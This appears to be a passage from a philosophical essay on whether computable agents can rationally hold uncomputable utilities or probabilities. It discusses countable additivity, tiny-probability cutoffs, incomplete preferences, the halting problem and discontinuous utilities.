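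In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) uses the principle to reach a norm about degrees of belief. Suppose someone thinks every whole number is equally likely to win an infinite lottery. Each number then has probability 0, although one of them is certain to win. These beliefs are finitely additive, which means that if two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. They are not countably additive, because this rule fails for the infinite list of tickets. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought a rational person could have such beliefs.

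Lopez-Wild argues that no computable agent can have coherent beliefs that violate countable additivity. The example is a lottery over the positive whole numbers in which each number has probability 0 of winning. A program learns about a set of numbers piece by piece and must estimate the probability that the winner is in the set, with an error of less than one half. It learns that the set contains 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The set might contain every number, in which case the probability is 1, so at some point the program must print an estimate above one half. Suppose it does this after learning that the set contains the numbers from 1 to m. If it then learns that the set contains nothing else, the right answer was 0, and the estimate was off by more than one half. Lopez-Wild concludes that agents with limited computing power, who ought to have coherent beliefs, ought to have countably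 additive ones.

This depends on how the agent receives the set. Suppose it considers only finite sets and sets that leave out finitely many numbers, and gets a finite description of each, such as "everything except 3 and 7". A simple program can then give every finite set probability 0 and every other set probability 1. These beliefs are finitely but not countably additive, so a computable agent can have such beliefs over a limited family of sets.

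Lopez-Wild presents computability as a middle position in a dispute between the philosophers Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends norms for ideal agents. She objects that theories of limited agents excuse a poor memory but not, for example, delusional reasoning, and that only convention separates the two. Thorstad replies that the relevant limits are those of an agent's cognitive architecture, such as the fixed capacity of its working memory. On his view, what is rational varies with an agent's abilities. Lopez-Wild avoids this by applying the same limit to every agent, namely what a Turing machine can compute.

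For values too fine to store, that advantage disappears. A Turing machine can match the fraction with 10^130 patternless digits, so a norm based on computability allows this value even though no physical agent can match it. If "can" takes memory into account, the norm excludes the fraction, but then what it allows depends on how much memory the agent has. In the model where an automaton reads binary digits, an agent with three bits could rationally have at most 384 different thresholds for B. A fourth bit would allow more, so adding memory could make an irrational preference rational, which is hard to believe.

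Gordon Belot's *That Does Not Compute* (2023) applies the principle differently. Many philosophers think that a rational person's degrees of belief should, in the right circumstances, match the chances. Belot argues that an account of chance has a shortcoming if it makes this norm impossible for computable agents to satisfy. The parallel argument about values would count against any account of value on which B is worth Ω, but not against the norm of maximising expected utility.

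The usual defence of unattainable norms is that an agent can approach an ideal that it can't reach. This is true of Ω in a limited sense, because an agent can compute lower bounds that get as close to Ω as we like, although it never knows how close they are. But no program's output converges to the halting probability of a universal machine with a halting oracle. If one did, a machine with the oracle could compute that number, which is impossible. Only countably many numbers are limits of a program's output, so this defence doesn't cover most uncomputable values.

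### How much precision a norm can demand

Another way to defend the agent is to deny that rationality ever asks for an exact match. Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, makes an argument like this about small probabilities. He was responding to the Pasadena game, devised by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the payoff is 2^n/n, which the player wins if n is odd and pays if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. It adds up to about 0.693 in this order, but reordering the terms can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. Smith's argument is roughly this:

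1. No norm for action demands infinite precision.
2. A norm that made an agent consider every outcome, however improbable, would demand infinite precision.
3. So for each lottery in each decision, there is some positive probability below which the agent may ignore outcomes.

An agent that ignores everything after the tenth toss values the game at about 0.646. Including the eleventh toss raises the value to 0.737, so the valuation still depends on the cutoff.

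In his reply, Hájek questioned how tolerant practical norms are and what role idealisation should play in decision theory. At least some norms seem to have no tolerance. For example, strict preferences that form a cycle are incoherent, however slight each preference is.

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that Smith must either give up dominance reasoning, which favours an option that is better in some cases and worse in none, or permit arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Suppose the cutoff for ignoring a risk is one in a million, and each press of a button pays a cent but has a one in two million chance of killing the agent. An agent that always ignores this risk will keep pressing. Two million presses would earn it $20,000, but with a 63% chance of dying before it finished. Smith allows the cutoff to depend on the context, so he could say that the agent should treat all the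 presses as one decision, but the agent would then have to know how many presses are coming.

Taking every small probability seriously also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, criticise "reckless" theories, on which a tiny chance of a large enough payoff can outweigh a modest certain one. They show that such theories conflict with plausible dominance principles and rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. Martin Smith notes that people commonly ignore small risks in everyday decisions, but that expected utility theory has no rule for doing so.

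Tiny differences in value are easier to handle than tiny probabilities. A probability of one in a billion can matter a great deal if the payoff is enormous, but an error of a billionth in B's normalised utility is only ever multiplied by a probability, so B loses at most a billionth of the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

A rounding tolerance that is harmless for most agents would ruin the ordinary decisions of an agent whose best outcome is worth far more than any other, such as one that values C at 0, B at 1 and A at 10^100. If it rounds B's normalised utility to nine decimal places, it treats B as worthless and will give it up for a 10^−101 chance of A, even though that chance is worth only a tenth as much as B.

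The tolerance also needs a justification. Razdan's preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* suggests that an agent should ignore any hypothesis less likely than a complete failure of its own reasoning, which might have a probability of 10^−10 in a well-designed system. The same approach suits values, because an agent with a 10^−10 chance of malfunctioning in each choice may already lose up to 10^−10 in expected utility. Rounding its normalised utilities to the nearest multiple of 2^−34 loses at most another 6 × 10^−11 per choice.

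Razdan also reports Smith's condition that the cutoff can't exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. This addresses Kenneth Arrow's worry that a fixed cutoff could make an agent ignore every outcome of a lottery. But the condition isn't enough by itself. If one outcome has a 0.2% chance and 499,000 others have a 0.0002% chance each, an agent with a cutoff of 0.2% considers only the first outcome and ignores 99.8% of the probability.

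If we allow a small error, the argument from "ought implies can" does not rule out a utility value such as Ω, because for any fixed error some finite program approximates Ω to within it. No single program can do this for every error, but a physical agent faces only finitely many choices, so for each such agent some fraction is close enough to Ω.

### An interval in place of a number

Instead of excusing an agent's errors, we could say that it has no preference in the cases it can't settle:

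1. An agent prefers one option to another only if it can establish that the option is better.
2. An agent that tries to value B at Ω can't always establish whether B or a given chance of A is better.
3. So its preferences are incomplete.
4. Incomplete preferences can be rational if they satisfy the other axioms.

In 1962, Robert Aumann began the study of preferences that leave some pairs of lotteries uncompared. He showed that, under suitable versions of the axioms other than completeness, some utility function still gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another. But the function doesn't show which pairs the agent leaves uncompared. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem with a set of utility functions. The agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p's expected utility is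 at least as high as q's under every function in the set.

For the agent in premise 2, the set contains one function for each value that B might still have. If the agent has established only the first 14 bits of the Ω with 64 known bits, it can only place B's value between 0.0078735 and 0.0079346, so it has no preference between B and a 0.79% chance of A. After it establishes 21 bits, the interval runs from about 0.0078750 to 0.0078754, and the agent prefers the lottery. It only needs to check the two ends of the interval, because expected utility is linear in B's value.

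More calculation shrinks the interval but never to a point, because no program can list upper bounds that come as close to Ω as we like.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent's preferences are irrational because they let it trade its way to a loss. Suppose the interval for B is 0.70 to 0.80, and the agent has a 76% chance of A. It has no preference between this lottery and B, so it may accept B in exchange. It also has no preference between B and a 74% chance of A, so it may then accept that lottery. It ends up with a lottery it knows is worse than the one it started with.

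The agent can also miss a sure gain. Suppose it will get a 74% chance of A if a fair coin lands heads, and B if the coin lands tails. One trader offers to replace the 74% chance with B. Another offers to replace B with a 76% chance of A. The agent has no preference about either offer, so it may refuse both. Accepting both would have given it B on heads and a 76% chance of A on tails, which is better by 0.01 whatever B is worth.

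Incomplete preferences permit the choices in these examples but don't require them. The agent could remember the options it has given up and refuse to end up with anything worse, or it could plan for both offers together. A simpler defence is to pick a number in the interval, such as 0.75, and always act on it. The agent's choices then satisfy all the VNM axioms. So money pumps give an agent a reason to act as if B had an exact value, but a fraction protects it as well as Ω would.

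If the agent later updates that number, a trader who has done more mathematics can still profit. Suppose the agent acts on 0.75 and trades a 74.9% chance of A for B. After further calculation, it lowers its estimate to 0.72 and trades B for a 72.1% chance of A, 2.8 percentage points less than it started with. The agent couldn't have foreseen this loss, so the loss is a sign of ignorance rather than incoherence.

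Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, holds that perfect rationality requires exact degrees of belief. He disagrees with philosophers who think the evidence can make exact degrees unreasonable, however much computing power the believer has. The interval for B, by contrast, exists only because the agent can't calculate further. One could therefore agree with Elga about perfect rationality and still think a finite agent does nothing wrong by having an interval.

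### Rational choice and the halting problem

A more sweeping argument concludes that no computable agent is rational, whatever its values:

1. A rational agent always chooses an option that is in fact best by its own preferences.
2. For any program, we can offer the agent a bet that the program halts or a bet that it never halts. The right bet gives A and the wrong one gives C.
3. A rational agent would therefore choose the right bet for every program.
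4. An agent that did this would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.
5. So no computable agent is rational.

Because the argument uses only the utilities 0 and 1, banning uncomputable values would not help a finite agent satisfy premise 1. When B is worth Ω, choosing between B and a chance q of A also depends on halting, because the agent has to determine whether the total probability of the programs that halt is above q.

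Premise 1 fails to distinguish the act that is in fact best from the act that is best given what the agent can work out. Someone who bets on a coin that has landed out of sight can choose sensibly and still lose. Similarly, an agent that thinks a program has a 30% chance of halting should bet that it never halts. That bet has an expected utility of 0.7 and is reasonable even if the program eventually halts.

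Unlike the coin's outcome, the fact that a program halts follows logically from the program's description. Standard probability theory requires logical omniscience, which means giving probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one knows. By that standard, an agent that knows the program but gives it a 30% chance of halting is incoherent if the program halts.

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person at a particular time, which includes anything the person doesn't know to be false. Someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, but has never put the two together may reasonably be unsure of q. Lopez-Wild calls this a compelling response to the worry about omniscience.

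On Hacking's approach, an agent can also ask whether a calculation is worth the time it takes. A logically omniscient agent never gains anything by calculating. Suppose the agent in the example can run the program for an hour before it bets, and thinks there is a 25% chance of seeing it halt. If the program halts, the agent bets that it halts and is certain to win. If not, the probability that it never halts rises from 0.7 to 0.7/0.75, or about 93%, and the agent bets on that. The expected utility of waiting is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7/0.75 = 0.95, compared with 0.7 for betting at once, so the agent should wait if the delay lowers its utility by less than 0.25.

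Working out how long to calculate is itself a calculation, so "what the agent can work out" isn't a perfectly clear standard. One could instead require only that an agent's provisional answers eventually settle on the best act. For any fraction q, an agent that values B at Ω can meet this standard by favouring the lottery until its lower bound on Ω passes q, then switching to B. It changes its mind at most once, though it may never know that its current answer is final.

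### Preferences that jump

The last argument concerns utility functions that are uncomputable because they are discontinuous, like Abram Demski's, which gives 10 if an agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski considers two reasons to require computable utilities. One is that an agent has to use its utility function in calculations, and the other is that the requirement seems to exclude nothing we care about. He rejects the first because an agent can calculate with expectations instead, and offers the button as a counterexample to the second. His case amounts to this:

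1. A theory of rational preference should exclude only incoherent preferences.
2. Preferring that the button is pressed at some time, whenever that may be, is coherent.
3. So the theory should allow this preference, although no program can compute the utility function.

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Demski that discontinuous utility functions are strange and poorly motivated, and pointed out that an agent with one may have no best policy. Demski explained that he wanted to cover every coherent preference to avoid ruling out any that people actually have.

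Some ordinary wishes have this form, such as wanting a species never to die out or a promise never to be broken. No finite stretch of history can show that such a wish has succeeded, though one event can show that it has failed. Kosoy's remark about policies applies to the reward for waiting, where pressing a day later is always better, but not to Demski's button, which has a best plan.

More troublingly, that reward can lead an agent to wait every day, each time for what seems a good reason, and end up with the worst outcome. This resembles a money pump, but it takes infinitely many steps. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that sure losses of this kind don't show that an agent is irrational, because an agent facing infinitely many decisions may be unable to commit itself to a good combination of them.

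A critic might suggest replacing the button preference with a computable one, for example by ignoring any first press after day 1,000,000. How good this substitute is depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives such a late press a probability of at most 10^−9, the substitute changes no option's expected utility by more than 2 × 10^−8. But an agent that was sure the first press would come on day 1,000,001 would misjudge the outcome's utility by 20. A value of Ω is easier to replace, because a close enough fraction is nearly right whatever the agent believes.

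### Which disagreements affect choices

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on what the agent should do. Others lead to different choices:

| Dispute | A choice that could depend on it |
|---|---|
| Are unavoidable errors about Ω irrational, excusable or within tolerance? | none |
| May an agent ignore tiny probabilities? | whether to press a button that pays a cent but has a one in two million chance of killing the agent |
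| May preferences be incomplete? | whether to refuse two offers that together guarantee a gain |
| Must a rational agent pick the best act in fact? | none, since the agent can act only on what it can work out |
| May preferences be discontinuous? | whether to take a certain first press on day 1,000,001 over an even chance of a press today or never |

In the last case, Demski's agent chooses the late press, which is worth 10, over the gamble, which is worth 0. An agent that ignores presses after day 1,000,000 values the late press at −10, so it chooses the gamble.

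The first row assumes that the agent keeps its value and approximates it. A ban would make the agent replace Ω with a number it can use, which can change what the agent does. The earlier agent values B at Ω and treats every value between 0.70 and 0.80 as equally likely, so it considers B exactly as good as a 75% chance of A. Learning whether Ω was above 0.75 before choosing between them would raise its expected utility from 0.75 to 0.7625, so it would give up to 0.0125 of utility for that information. An agent that has replaced Ω with exactly 0.75 would make the same choices between lotteries for now, but it would give up nothing to learn more about Ω.
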